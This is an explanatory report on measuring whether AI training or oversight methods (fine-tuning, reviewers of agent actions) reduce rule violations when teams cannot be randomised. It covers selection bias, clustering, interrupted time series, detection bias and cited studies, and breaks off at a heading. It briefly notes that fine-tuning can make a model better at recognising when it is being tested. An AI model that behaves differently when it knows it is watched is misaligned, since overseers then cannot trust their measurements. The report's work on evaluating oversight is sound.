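# Measuring whether an AI training or oversight method works when development teams cannot be randomly assigned to it

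## What is being measured, and why teams cannot be randomised

Companies that build AI systems keep changing how they train and oversee them. A developer may add a fine-tuning step, which is a further round of training on examples of good conduct. It may also have a person or a second model review an agent's actions before they run. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in many steps with tools such as a browser or a terminal. In this report, a method is any practice, like these two, that a developer adopts in the hope that its models will break fewer rules. Whether a method works is a causal question. The developer has to compare how its models behave with the method to how the same models would have behaved without it, on the same tasks in the same weeks.

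The standard way to test whether a method works is a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the method and who does not. Medical researchers have relied on these trials for decades, and economists also use them. Within an AI developer, the obvious groups to randomise are development teams, since teams adopt working practices. Often this is not possible, and the developer has to use other designs, each of which relies on some assumption instead of random assignment.

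### Potential outcomes and random assignment

Statisticians define a causal effect by means of potential outcomes. Take a team, i, and write Yᵢ(1) for its outcome if it uses the method and Yᵢ(0) for its outcome over the same period if it does not. The effect on that team is

Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

and nobody can observe it, because the team either uses the method or does not. One of the two numbers is always missing, and every evaluation design is a way of finding a stand-in for it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for trials of what access to AI does for people, uses "treatment effect" for this difference. It prefers the term to the popular "uplift", since an effect can also be negative or nil.

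In a hypothetical company with 12 development teams, agents break a rule in 40 of every 1,000 runs, where a run is one attempt by an agent at one task from start to finish. This violation rate is already falling by 2 a month for reasons unrelated to the method. The method lowers the rate by 6 as soon as a team starts to use it, and the reduction stays at 6. After three months, an average team would have a rate of 34 without the method and 28 with it. The company does not know these rates or the size of the method's effect, and has to find them out.

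Suppose it lets the teams choose. Six of them give their agents routine tasks and have a rate of 12; six work on harder tasks and have a rate of 68, which makes the average of 40. If the routine teams volunteer, their rate drops to 6, and a comparison of users with non-users gives 6 − 68 = −62, ten times the true effect. In general,

E[Y | D=1] − E[Y | D=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D=1] + {E[Y(0) | D=1] − E[Y(0) | D=0]}

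where D is 1 for teams that use the method and 0 for the rest, and E stands for an average. The left side is the raw comparison, −62. On the right stands the effect on the users, −6, and then, in braces, the selection bias: the gap between the groups that would have existed if nobody had used the method, 12 − 68 = −56.

Random assignment removes the selection bias on average. A coin toss does not depend on a team's tasks, talent or enthusiasm, so across all possible assignments the two groups have the same average Y(0). The same is true of every other characteristic of the teams, including those nobody recorded, and no statistical adjustment can guarantee that.

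Random assignment balances the groups only on average, and with just 12 teams a single draw can easily leave them unbalanced. There are 924 ways to pick six teams out of 12, and only 400 of them put three routine teams and three hard-task teams in each group. In the other 524, about 57 per cent, the groups differ by at least about 19 violations per 1,000 runs before the method is applied. A company that knows which teams have the hard tasks can rule out those splits by drawing lots separately among the routine teams and among the hard-task teams, but it can do this only for differences it knows about.

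### What the method attaches to

A method can apply to a whole company, a team, a trained model, a run or a single decision within a run. A review step is easy to apply selectively because software can switch it on for one team and not another, for every second run, or for one command and not the next. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) presents a framework that relies on this flexibility to randomise checks inside agent runs.

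A training step is much harder to give to some teams and not others. In the invented company, as in many real ones, the teams start from a shared base model and adapt it with prompts, tools and perhaps some training of their own. If the method changes the base model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, all 12 teams get the method on the day the new weights go live. From then on no team has D = 0, so Y(0) is missing for all of them.

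The company could keep the old weights running for six of the 12 teams, but this would compare two models, so the sample size would be two rather than 12. Any difference between the models might come from the method or from chance differences between the training runs, and adding more teams would not help tell which. To measure the effect of the training step, the company would have to train several models with it and several without.

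### What "infeasible" can mean

A developer may call a trial of teams infeasible for quite different reasons. One is a safety rule that requires the method everywhere. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues for requiring structured safety documentation, including technical safeguards, before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. The company already monitors its frontier models in all internal deployments that use tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), so no team with a tool-using model could serve as an unmonitored control.

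In other cases, no rule forbids random assignment, but the company has too few teams for chance to even out the differences between them. Sometimes the teams share code and models, so the method also reaches teams that were not assigned to it. The release schedule may also be so short that a new model replaces the old one before the runs are finished.

A company that cannot deny the method to anybody may still be able to randomise the order in which teams start using it, the timing of periods with and without it, or its intensity, such as the share of runs that a reviewer sees.

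| Obstacle | Order | Timing | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule requires the method everywhere | Yes, if the rule allows a gradual start | Start dates only, up to the deadline | Yes, above the required minimum |
| Too few teams | Yes, but with few comparisons | Yes; each team serves as its own comparison | Yes, best run by run |
| Teams share code and models | Only for whole groups that share | Yes, if all teams switch together | Yes, if nothing learnt in one run carries over to others |
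| Release schedule too short | Only if the whole roll-out fits before the release | Only if the effect comes and goes within days | Yes, run by run |

A rule that every team must adopt a method can still leave room to randomise when each team starts. A company with a handful of trained reviewers cannot start reviewing in 12 teams on the same day, so it has to choose an order. Drawing lots is as fair as any other way of choosing, and the teams still waiting serve as a temporary control group. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run studies of how AI affects human performance. One of them thought companies were missing an opportunity, since they often release products in phases anyway and could add experimental variation with little extra effort. Randomising teams is impossible only when a rule takes full effect everywhere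 on one day and at one fixed intensity.

### The argument against withholding

Many people would object to a control group even where the company could easily have one. Their argument has four premises.

1. The method prevents violations.
2. Violations harm users and third parties.
3. A company that can prevent harm at a reasonable cost ought to do so.
4. A control group goes without the method for as long as the trial lasts.

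It follows that a company with a control group allows harm that it ought to have prevented.

The usual reply is that nobody yet knows whether the method prevents violations, which is why the trial is needed. Many methods that look sensible do nothing, and some may do harm, for example if reviewers with hundreds of approvals a day start approving requests with little scrutiny, or if engineers who trust the reviewers drop their own checks. Medical researchers call this genuine uncertainty equipoise, and many treat it as a condition for randomising patients. As long as it lasts, the control group is not losing a known benefit.

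This reply is right about what the company knows, but it does not settle what the company should do, because the two possible mistakes are unequal. Applying a useless review step wastes the reviewers' time. Withholding a useful one lets through 6 extra violations per 1,000 runs, or 36 if six teams go without it for 1,000 runs each, and one of the 36 may be an agent that deletes a customer's records. Let p be the probability that the method works as hoped, H the average harm of a violation and C the cost of the method per 1,000 runs. Suppose too that otherwise the method does nothing. Using it is then better than withholding it when

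p × 6 × H > C.

If H is $1,000 and C is $500 (both figures, like the company, are invented), this holds for any p above about 8 per cent. So a company can have good reason to use a method even when it is far from knowing that the method works.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that the method might raise the violation rate. It also leaves out the harm of mistakenly believing that a method works, which continues after the trial would have ended because the company keeps paying for the method and may take bigger risks because it trusts it. On balance, the inequality of harms is a strong reason not to leave teams unprotected for long where violations are grave. It is only a weak reason against randomly choosing the order in which teams get the method when some would have to wait anyway, or against running a trial in a sealed test environment where a violation hurts nobody.

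### Interference between teams

When we write Yᵢ(1) and Yᵢ(0), we assume that team i's outcome depends only on its own assignment. Interference occurs when one team's assignment changes another team's outcome. In the worst case, team i has a different potential outcome for each of the 2¹² = 4,096 ways of assigning the 12 teams.

Teams without the method can still benefit from it if they copy the safer prompts of a team that has it, or if the shared model learns from runs that reviewers have corrected. If the untreated teams get half the benefit, an average rate of 40 falls to 37 for them and 34 for the treated teams. The measured effect is then 3, although the rate would fall by 6 if every team adopted the method. Interference can also exaggerate the effect, for example if the company moves its best engineers from the untreated teams to staff the reviews, which makes those teams worse and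 the method look better than it is.

The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed worried about two versions of this problem. In a spillover, people in the control group benefit indirectly, through colleagues and shared strategies. In contamination, they get hold of the AI tool themselves. One interviewee expected much more cheating than in a drug trial, where patients in the control group probably have no way to obtain the drug. The interviewees' proposed remedies included locked-down laptops, staggered schedules and an "amnesty" after the study for participants who admitted to cheating. All this concerned people with and without access to AI, so it applies to the oversight of agents only by analogy. However, workplaces were among the settings where spillovers seemed most likely, and sharing is central to the work of a software company.

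The standard remedy is to assign teams that share code as one block, but this leaves few units to randomise. If the 12 teams form four such blocks, there are only six ways to choose two of them, so the most favourable ranking possible would occur by luck in one trial out of six. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a p-value below 0.005 for novel claims. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the method did nothing. With 12 separate teams, six on each side, the smallest p-value an analyst can reach by counting the possible splits is 2 in 924, or about 0.002. With ten teams, five on each side, it is 2 in 252, or about 0.008, so the company could not meet the standard with this test however well its method worked.

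### Clustering and the design effect

Counting runs makes a trial of teams look far bigger than it is. With 1,000 runs from each of 12 teams, the company has 12,000 runs, but runs from the same team resemble each other because they share the same kinds of task, prompts and tools. The intra-team correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of the total variation among runs that lies between teams. The difference between routine teams at 12 and hard-task teams at 68 corresponds to a ρ of only about 0.02.

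It is anything but. The design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate, is

1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 999 × 0.02 ≈ 21

where m is the number of runs per team. Dividing 12,000 by 21 leaves about 570, so the 12,000 runs carry the information of about 570 independent ones.

An analyst who overlooked this would calculate a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 3.4 violations per 1,000 runs for the difference between six treated and six untreated teams. The correct figure is √21 times as large, or nearly 16, which is too large to detect an effect of 6. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists a closely related mistake among its threats, in which researchers randomise and analyse individuals although influence spreads through whole teams, and so overstate their precision.

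Collecting more runs from the same teams barely helps. At 10,000 runs a team, the design effect rises to about 201, so the 120,000 runs give about as much information as 597 independent runs. More runs can't raise that number above 12 ÷ 0.02 = 600. To get past this limit, the company would need more teams, or a design that compares each team with its own past, which removes much of the standing difference between teams.

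### Models that change during a trial

Waiting for more data has another drawback in AI, since the model may change in the meantime. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 of the 53 people they had approached. Only one worked at an AI company, so the findings mainly reflect the experience of outside researchers. The interviews covered 16 studies, all but one of them randomised, with a median of 110 participants. One practitioner had planned a study around a public model, then found that what was nominally the same model was refusing more requests. The provider had updated it, and the earlier version was no longer available. An unnoticed update during a three-month study would mean "comparing apples and oranges".

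If a model update reaches treated and untreated groups at the same time, the comparison between them stays fair, although it now measures the method's effect under a changing model. If one group gets the update earlier, researchers cannot separate the update's effect from the method's. Outside researchers can do little about this beyond asking the provider for a fixed version. A developer that studies its own teams controls the versions and can freeze them if its release schedule allows.

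*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists "model version drift" alongside threats that trial designers have known about for much longer: the people who drop out differ from those who stay, people with access to the AI use it less than planned or in other ways, and something else happens in the company halfway through the trial. The list is a useful checklist, but as the document acknowledges, nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research. The document also leaves out studies without random assignment, though it grants that some organisations may find them more feasible.

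### A security programme for 19 teams

In software security, Weir (2020) wanted evidence about teams but could not have a control group. *Using Workshops to Improve Security in Software Development Teams* describes a package of workshops tried with 19 development teams in 11 organisations, three organisations in a first round and eight in a second. The developers played a game in which they chose security improvements for a fictional product, then listed the threats to their own. With monthly follow-up sessions, the whole programme took three to four months.

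Weir wrote that running a second team in parallel for comparison was "not practical". In the first round he instead deduced a baseline from each team's starting situation and its leaders' existing plans for security. He in effect estimated Y(0) by informed judgement, and he took care not to credit the workshops with changes that came from earlier plans or customers' demands. Readers have to trust that judgement because there is no untreated team to check it against.

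Weir selected the eight organisations in the second round opportunistically, through his university and business contacts and developer conferences, so the teams were not a cross-section of the industry. Several groups had asked for the workshops. Such teams may well have improved without them, and by more than the average team would.

To measure the effect in the second round, Weir and a second coder read the interviews from before and after the workshops. They rated each group's engagement with each security technique, such as code review or threat assessment, on a five-step scale from "no mention" to "established". Their agreement on the ratings that Weir labels active was poor at first, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.18 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). It rose to 0.46 after they discussed their differences and amended their codes.

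Where a group seemed to have regressed, Weir reset the "after" value to the "before" value. No participant had spoken of dropping a technique, so he reasoned that the interviewees had simply said less about it the second time. He made this correction in fewer than six of more than a hundred cases, and by one step each time, so it cannot account for much of the reported progress. But the rule corrects only apparent declines. A group that forgot to mention a technique in the first interview and remembered it in the second still counts as having improved, while the opposite error, which would offset this, is removed. Under such a rule, even workshops that had no effect would tend to show a small average gain. The scale also records only practices, and Weir wrote that he could not quantify any improvement in security itself.

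One of the three companies in the first round was already becoming more aware of security when the workshops began. Weir could say only that the workshops had contributed to this trend, and nobody can work out how much from interviews held before and after them.

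## Before-and-after comparisons without a control group

A company that cannot keep any team off a method usually compares the violation rate after adoption with the rate before it. This takes little planning because the company already logs its runs. Suppose the invented company introduces the method in all 12 teams on the same day. The rate was 40 in the last month without the method and is 24 in the fifth month with it, so the company reports a drop of 16. But the rate was already falling by 2 a month and would have dropped by 10 over those five months anyway, so the method caused only 6 of the 16.

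In the notation of potential outcomes, with month 0 as the last month before the change, the comparison splits into two parts:

Y₅(1) − Y₀(0) = {Y₅(1) − Y₅(0)} + {Y₅(0) − Y₀(0)}

24 − 40 = (24 − 30) + (30 − 40)

The first term on the right, −6, is the effect of the method. The second, −10, is the change that would have happened without it. Anyone who credits the method with the whole drop assumes that the second term is zero, meaning that nothing else would have changed the outcome. People seldom state this assumption, and it is rarely true in a company that replaces its models every few months.

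### Background trends

Violation rates drift even without a new method, because engineers rewrite prompts that caused trouble and learn which tasks to keep away from agents. A before-and-after comparison counts these changes as part of the method's effect, so the error grows with the time between the two measurements. If the rate starts at 40 and is already falling by 2 a month, a method that lowers it by 6 will bring it to 32 after one month, an apparent drop of 8. After a year the rate would be 10 and the apparent drop 30, five times the true effect. The method would seem to keep improving even though its effect had not changed.

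Measuring soon after the change keeps this error small, but one month on either side provides little data, and the comparison would miss an effect that takes longer to appear.

### Other changes in the same month

AI developers tend to make several changes at once, so a release may include a new base model, a new system prompt and tighter permissions along with the method being evaluated. If the new base model lowers the rate by 5, the invented company's rate in the fifth month is 19 and the apparent drop is 21. The company can tell from its records that two things changed, but not how much each contributed.

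A sudden change in an outcome just after an intervention is weaker evidence that the intervention worked than it looks. In July 2000, Florida stopped requiring helmets for most adult motorcyclists. Deaths had been falling since 1975, and they rose sharply as soon as the law changed. Several studies attributed the increase to the repeal. In *Challenges to validity in single-group interrupted time series analysis*, Linden found that motorcycle registrations in Florida had closely tracked deaths, with a correlation of 0.95. Deaths also began rising in other states, which had not repealed their helmet laws. Motorcycle registrations had increased across the country from 2000 on, which could not be discovered from Florida's death figures alone.

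An AI developer can separate the effect of a method from that of a new base model by delaying the new model for two months. It can also run the old and new models on the same tasks without the method, then subtract the difference in their results from the total before-and-after change. The subtraction works only if the two effects add together and the models behave in the test as they do in real work.

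### A changed mix of tasks

An average can fall although no team's agents behave any better. If routine tasks, with their rate of 12, grow from half of the invented company's runs to 60 per cent, and the hard tasks stay at 68, the average becomes

0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 68 = 34.4,

a fall of 5.6 that a reader could easily mistake for the method's 6.

The remedy is to calculate the rate separately for each kind of task and then weight the results by the original mix. With the method in use and no background trend, the rates would be 6 and 62. Weighted by the new mix they average 28.4, which suggests a drop of 11.6, but weighted by the old mix they average 34, which gives the correct drop of 6. This only works for kinds of task that the company records. It also leaves open what to do if the method itself changed the mix, for example if engineers got tired of waiting for reviewers and stopped giving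 agents the hard tasks. The method would then lower the overall rate by keeping hard tasks away from agents, which is not what the company intended.

### Regression to the mean

Companies often introduce safeguards after something has gone wrong. A team has a terrible month, management notices, and the reviewers arrive the week after. But a terrible month is partly bad luck, and the next one will tend to be better whether or not anybody intervenes. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the average and the spread of the rates stay the same from month to month, and the relation between months is linear, a team's expected rate in the second of two months is

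E[Y₂ | Y₁ = y] = μ + r(y − μ)

where y is its rate in the first month, μ the mean over all teams and r the correlation between the two months.

For example, a group of teams that do similar work might have a steady mean rate of 40 and a month-to-month correlation of 0.5. If management picks one team because its rate was 60, that team's expected rate next month is 40 + 0.5 × 20 = 50, even without an intervention. If the method lowers the expected rate to 44, the expected drop is 16, of which 10 is regression to the mean and 6 is the effect of the method.

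The mean in the formula has to come from comparable teams. The hard-task teams in the invented company have a usual rate of 68, so a month at 68 is normal for them and gives no reason to expect improvement.

*Evaluating the impact of healthcare interventions using routine data* (Clarke, Conti and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a service that coordinated care for older people. The service tracked the same patients before and after they joined, and found that they spent fewer days in hospital and made fewer emergency visits afterwards. But a patient may well have been invited to join because of a health crisis, then recovered for reasons unrelated to the service.

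The company can take either of two simple precautions. It can pick teams by their average over several months, which is less affected by luck than a single month's rate. If the correlation between any two months is 0.5, a team that averages 60 over four months has an expected rate of 56 in the next, so the spurious improvement shrinks from 10 to 4. Or it can use the bad month only to choose the team and take the baseline from a later month, before the method starts. This leaves the team with the worst recent record without the method for another month, which may be hard to defend.

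### The interrupted time series

The usual first repair for a before-and-after comparison is to collect many measurements on both sides of the change. An analyst fits a line to the earlier ones, projects it past the date of the change, and takes the gap between the projection and the actual figures as the effect. This is an interrupted time series, and the standard model for it is a segmented regression:

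Y = a + bt + c·After + d·(time since change) + error

Here t is the number of months since the start of the data, and After is 0 before the change and 1 from then on. The time since the change is 0 in the first month with the method, 1 in the next, and so on. The coefficient b is the slope before the change, c is the immediate jump, and d is the change in slope.

Suppose the invented company has 12 months of earlier data, in which the rate fell steadily from 62 to 40. The fitted line is 64 − 2t, so the projection for month 17, the fifth with the method, is 30. The actual rate is 24, and the regression correctly estimates a jump of c = −6 and a slope change of d = 0. These estimates would be wrong if something else had also affected the rate. In each row of the table, the method's true effect is a jump of −6 and no change in slope.

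| What else happens after month 12 | Rates in months 13 to 17 | Estimated jump, c | Estimated change in slope, d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the old trend continues | 32, 30, 28, 26, 24 | −6 | 0 |
| A new base model cuts the rate by 5 in month 13 | 27, 25, 23, 21, 19 | −11 | 0 |
| The same model arrives in month 15 | 32, 30, 23, 21, 19 | −6 | −1.5 |
| The background fall stops | 34, 34, 34, 34, 34 | −4 | +2 |

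In the second row, the company would conclude that the method prevents 11 violations per 1,000 runs, and more data could not correct this because the two changes happened on the same date. In the third row, the analyst can add a second After term for the new model to separate its effect from the method's. Without that term, the method seems to grow more effective every month. In the last row, the regression makes a useful method look harmful by the fifth month, when its estimated effect is −4 + 4 × 2 = +4. This is a realistic danger, since a rate of 40 cannot keep falling by 2 a month for more than 20 months.

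Baicker and Svoronos (2019), in *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design*, give three requirements for the projection. First, anticipation of the change must not have altered the trend before it. People who expect a cigarette tax stock up in advance, for example, and engineers who expect reviewers in March may rush their riskiest jobs through in February. Second, the earlier trend must be one that would have continued without the method. Third, the model must have the right shape, usually a straight line. Nobody can fully check these requirements against the data, because all three concern what would have happened without the method.

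### How many time points

Baicker and Svoronos consider it good practice to have at least 12 time points and 100 observations on each side of the change, though other researchers have accepted six time points. For rare events, 100 observations are far too few. If violations occur at a rate of 40 per 1,000 runs, 100 runs would contain about four.

Having many baseline points helps because small errors in the slope become large errors in the projection. A fitted line pivots around the middle of the baseline, which is 10.5 months before month 17 in the invented company. If the estimated slope is wrong by 0.5 a month, the projection for month 17 is wrong by about 5, nearly the size of the whole effect. With 12 baseline months, errors of that size would be common if random noise in the monthly rate had a standard deviation of 6. The company could get more points by switching to weekly figures,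 but three months of weekly data give little information about a trend that takes a year to appear.

Successive months also tend to resemble each other even after the analyst allows for the trend, which is called autocorrelation. For example, a faulty tool may cause violations every month until somebody repairs it. If the errors in neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further month, then an average over 12 months carries about as much information as 4 independent months. An ordinary regression doesn't account for this, so its standard errors are usually too small. Analysts can test for autocorrelation and use standard errors that allow for it, such as those of Newey and West, but Baicker and Svoronos cite a review of 220 studies of drug use, about a third of which had not attempted this.

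Hospitals often use a control chart to find out whether a process has changed. They plot each measurement in order, draw limits three standard deviations above and below the average, and investigate any point outside them. Portela, Pronovost and colleagues (2015) report in *How to study improvement interventions* that a chart with 25 points has a 6.5 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. They also warn against choosing the periods before and after the change once the data have been collected, since this makes bias much more likely. A control chart would suit a developer that measures its violation rate every week and wants an early warning, but the developer would still have to find the cause of any alarm.

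### The same articles analysed in two ways

A study of medical journals shows how much the choice of analysis can matter. STROBE, published in 2007, is a checklist of 22 items that authors should report in an observational study. *Impact of STROBE Statement Publication on Quality of Observational Study Reporting* (Bastuji-Garin, Sbidian and colleagues, 2013) examined whether the checklist had improved reporting. The researchers scored 456 articles from four dermatology journals by the share of applicable items that each reported adequately. They masked the publication dates so that the scorers' expectations would not influence the result.

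The median score rose from 48 per cent in 2004–05 to 58 per cent in 2008–10 (p < 0.001). But it was already 58 per cent in 2006–07, so a before-and-after comparison shows a gain of ten percentage points or none, depending on which years count as "before".

The interrupted time series showed that the average score was already rising by 1.19 percentage points every half-year before the checklist appeared. The midpoints of the first and last periods are nine half-years apart, so the old trend alone predicts a gain of nearly 11 points, slightly more than the ten that occurred. After publication, the slope fell by 0.40 points per half-year, a change well within the range expected by chance (p = 0.64).

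Bastuji-Garin and colleagues' conclusion that STROBE had not affected the quality of reports goes somewhat beyond their data. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in slope runs from −2.20 to +1.41, so the rate of improvement could have more than doubled without the study detecting it. Their model also had no term for an immediate jump in quality, because they expected the checklist to spread gradually. They did show that the ten-point gain was not evidence that STROBE had improved the reports.

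### A test against a randomised experiment

An interrupted time series can also do worse than the crude comparison it is meant to improve on. Baicker and Svoronos showed this with data from the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment. In 2008 Oregon had too few places in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, for everyone who wanted one, so it drew about 30,000 names by lottery from a waiting list of 90,000. Researchers could therefore compare winners and losers as in a randomised trial. Among 24,646 people in the Portland area, winning the lottery raised emergency-department visits over about 19 months by 0.101 per person, an increase of about 10 per cent on the losers' average of 1.022.

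Baicker and Svoronos then analysed only the lottery winners, as an evaluator without a control group would have to do. They had 72 fortnightly measurements, 31 of them from before the lottery. They fitted a simple segmented regression and three refinements of it, and also calculated the plain before-and-after difference.

| Analysis | Estimated effect on visits per person | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
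| Randomised comparison | +0.101 | 0.029 |
| Plain before-and-after difference | +0.037 | 0.012 |
| Time series, simple | −0.280 | 0.087 |
| Time series, adjusted for flu | −0.291 | 0.104 |
| Time series, sign-up period modelled separately | −0.069 | 0.083 |
| Time series, aligned on each person's notification date | −0.228 | 0.056 |

All four time-series estimates had the wrong sign, and three were statistically significant. An official who relied on them would have concluded that insurance reduces emergency department visits. The plain difference had the right sign but was little more than a third of the size of the effect.

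The likely cause is how people joined the waiting list. Sign-up began in January 2008, and hospitals probably encouraged uninsured patients to join, so the list included a disproportionate number of people who had just visited an emergency department. Visits among the future winners therefore rose before the lottery, especially in the last few weeks. The simple regression extended this rise and predicted about 0.038 visits per person per fortnight by the end of the study. The fitted figure was about 0.026, so the gap appeared to be an effect of insurance. Economists call this pattern Ashenfelter's dip, after a study of job training in which people's earnings had fallen just before they enrolled. It is related to regression to the mean, but it is a worse problem for a time series because the analyst extends a temporary change as if it were a lasting trend.

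The refinements mostly agreed with each other, but they all used the same misleading baseline, so their agreement was not evidence that the estimates were right. A more useful test searched for the largest break in the series without a date specified in advance. It found one at the end of December 2007, just before sign-up began and two months before the lottery. Further tests found 11 significant breaks before the lottery and six after it. Baicker and Svoronos suggest that evaluators run such tests first and distrust the design if the largest break falls on the wrong date or the baseline has many breaks.

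The design has done better elsewhere than in Oregon. Baicker and Svoronos cite work by Fretheim and colleagues, who reanalysed cluster-randomised trials of nine interventions in health facilities, such as alerts and decision aids for doctors. For all but one intervention, the interrupted time series largely agreed with the trial. However, Fretheim and colleagues counted results as agreeing if their 95 per cent confidence intervals overlapped, which is a lenient standard. Even one of the Oregon failures would meet it, because the interval for the analysis with a separate sign-up period (about −0.23 to +0.09) overlaps the interval for the randomised comparison (about +0.04 to +0.16).

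The two sets of results are compatible if the accuracy of a before-and-after comparison depends mostly on why the method started when it did. An AI developer that introduces reviews on a date it fixed long in advance has a fair chance of getting a sound baseline. If it introduces them because violations have been rising for three months, it is in much the same position as Oregon, and projecting that rise forward would make almost any method look effective.

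### A productivity mandate for 802 developers

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within 12 months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The outcome is productivity rather than safety, but attributing a change in it to a particular cause poses the same difficulty.

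The company met its target on a plain before-and-after comparison. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many. He and colleagues attributed only part of this increase to AI. Developers had started using AI tools in different months, so the researchers could compare each developer's change in output with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. The remaining factor of about 1.4 reflects whatever else was changing across the company. Some of that may also be due to AI, because the method excludes any gain that reached everyone at once.

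Even the 1.46 figure is less certain than it looks. A jump of about 12 per cent when a developer starts using AI accounts for less than a third of it on the regression's logarithmic scale. The rest comes from a link between output and accumulated use, which He and colleagues treat as an association because people who produce more code also accumulate more use. Their estimates for adoption as a single step ranged from about 14 to 42 per cent across statistical methods, and two of the more cautious estimates were not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The evidence that AI raised output is fairly strong, but the size of the increase remains uncertain.

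The effect of the mandate is much harder to determine because the mandate began for everyone on the same day. That left no comparison group, and any other company-wide change at that time would look the same in the data. Output shifted by only about 10 per cent at that date, but the mandate may still have worked by getting developers to take up the tools. Most of them started using Claude Code, one of the two main tools, in the wave that followed.

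The effects of new AI models were just as hard to isolate. Three major models came out during the study, and output rose after each. He and colleagues also tested a fake release date in August 2025, when no new model came out. The estimated jump was as large as those at the real dates, so the estimates reflected the general rise in AI use. Any developer can run this placebo test on its own data, and one that finds an "effect" at a date when nothing happened has no good reason to believe the effect at the real date.

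The study also recorded a change in oversight between early 2025 and April 2026. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. But the number of pull requests tripled over the same period and their median size grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the comparison can't establish that automated review is as good as human review. He et al. treat the figures only as evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and they point out that such measures miss many defects.

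### Three eras of code review in 207 projects

In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied the move to AI reviewers more directly. They collected 1.02 million pull requests from 207 open-source projects and divided each project's history into three eras. The first era ends with the project's first review by a large language model (LLM), and the second ends with its first review by an AI agent. Unlike a simple LLM reviewer, an agent can look up other parts of the project and run tools before it comments. All 207 projects went through all three eras, so there was no control group.

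Zhong and colleagues sorted the projects into three groups, and review became faster in two of them. They measured speed as days from opening a pull request to the decision, per thousand lines of changed code. In projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, this figure fell from 8.5 in the first era to 6.0 in the third. In projects that used few LLM reviewers but then adopted agents quickly, it fell from 10.4 to 5.9. In projects that used LLM reviewers heavily from the start, it began at 5.4 and hardly changed.

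The study shows that these differences exist, but not that AI reviewers caused them. Zhong and colleagues compared averages between eras without extending earlier trends forward, so a project whose reviews had been speeding up for years would show the same improvement. The eras began at different times in different projects, so one event is unlikely to explain all the differences. But AI coding tools were spreading throughout the period, from May 2022 to February 2026, and may have changed both the code and how people reviewed it.

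The mix of work changed too. In the gradual group, LLM reviewers took part in routine maintenance at twice the rate of other work, whereas agents took part more often in new features and restructuring code. The size of the changes also matters, because the measure divides by lines changed. If the typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, as it did at the company He and colleagues studied, days per thousand lines would fall by about 43 per cent even if decisions took just as long. Size is probably not the whole explanation, since the share of pull requests with more than 500 changed lines stayed flat over the eras and fewer of them waited over two days for a decision.

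Zhong and colleagues also looked for signs of poor reviewing. In the group with heavy early use of LLMs, the share of pull requests with at least one such sign rose by 8.0 percentage points in the second era. Most of the rise came from a rule that flags a pull request when the same reviewer handles at least half of its author's work. LLM reviewers took part in 91 per cent of that group's pull requests. A project that installed a single AI reviewer would trigger the rule almost automatically, however good the reviews were, so the change under study also changed what the rule measured.

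## When the method changes the measurement

Many methods for controlling AI agents affect how their own results are measured, as the AI reviewers did in the 207 open-source projects. Reviewers prevent some violations, but they also notice others that nobody would have recorded without them. Fine-tuning can improve a model's conduct and also make it better at recognising when it is being tested.

Random assignment does not solve this problem. It balances the characteristics that teams had before the method started, but the change in measurement comes afterwards and affects only the teams with the method. A randomised trial would then correctly estimate the method's effect on the records, which can differ from its effect on behaviour and even have the opposite sign.

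### Violations that nobody recorded

Suppose the invented company detects half of all violations and has no background trend. The true rate is 40 per 1,000 runs, so 20 appear in the records. The method lowers the true rate to 34, but the reviewers also read what the agents do, which raises the share of violations detected to 80 per cent. The recorded rate is now 0.8 × 34, or about 27, so the method appears to add about 7 violations per 1,000 runs when it actually prevents 6.

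Write V for the true rate and d for the share detected, with the subscript 1 for teams with the method and 0 for teams without it. The difference in recorded violations is

d₁V₁ − d₀V₀ = d₀(V₁ − V₀) + V₁(d₁ − d₀)

27.2 − 20 = 0.5 × (−6) + 34 × 0.3

The first term on the right, −3, is the true effect, halved because the company used to miss half the violations. The second, +10.2, is the detection bias. If d is the same for both groups, the second term is zero and the records show the correct proportional fall of 15 per cent, however many violations the company misses. In this example, the method would look useful only if the company detected less than about 59 per cent of violations with the method in use.

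The bias can also make a method look better than it is. If engineers begin to settle problems by talking to the reviewer instead of filing a report, d might fall from 50 to 40 per cent. Recorded problems would then fall from 20 to 16 with no change in what the agents do. This is the more dangerous error, because the company would keep a useless method and rely on it.

False alarms also matter when violations are rare. A monitor that wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean runs adds nearly 10 false violations per 1,000 runs, which is more than the method's effect. If the false-alarm rate doubled when the method arrived, the increase would hide the improvement.

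### A scaffold that altered the questions

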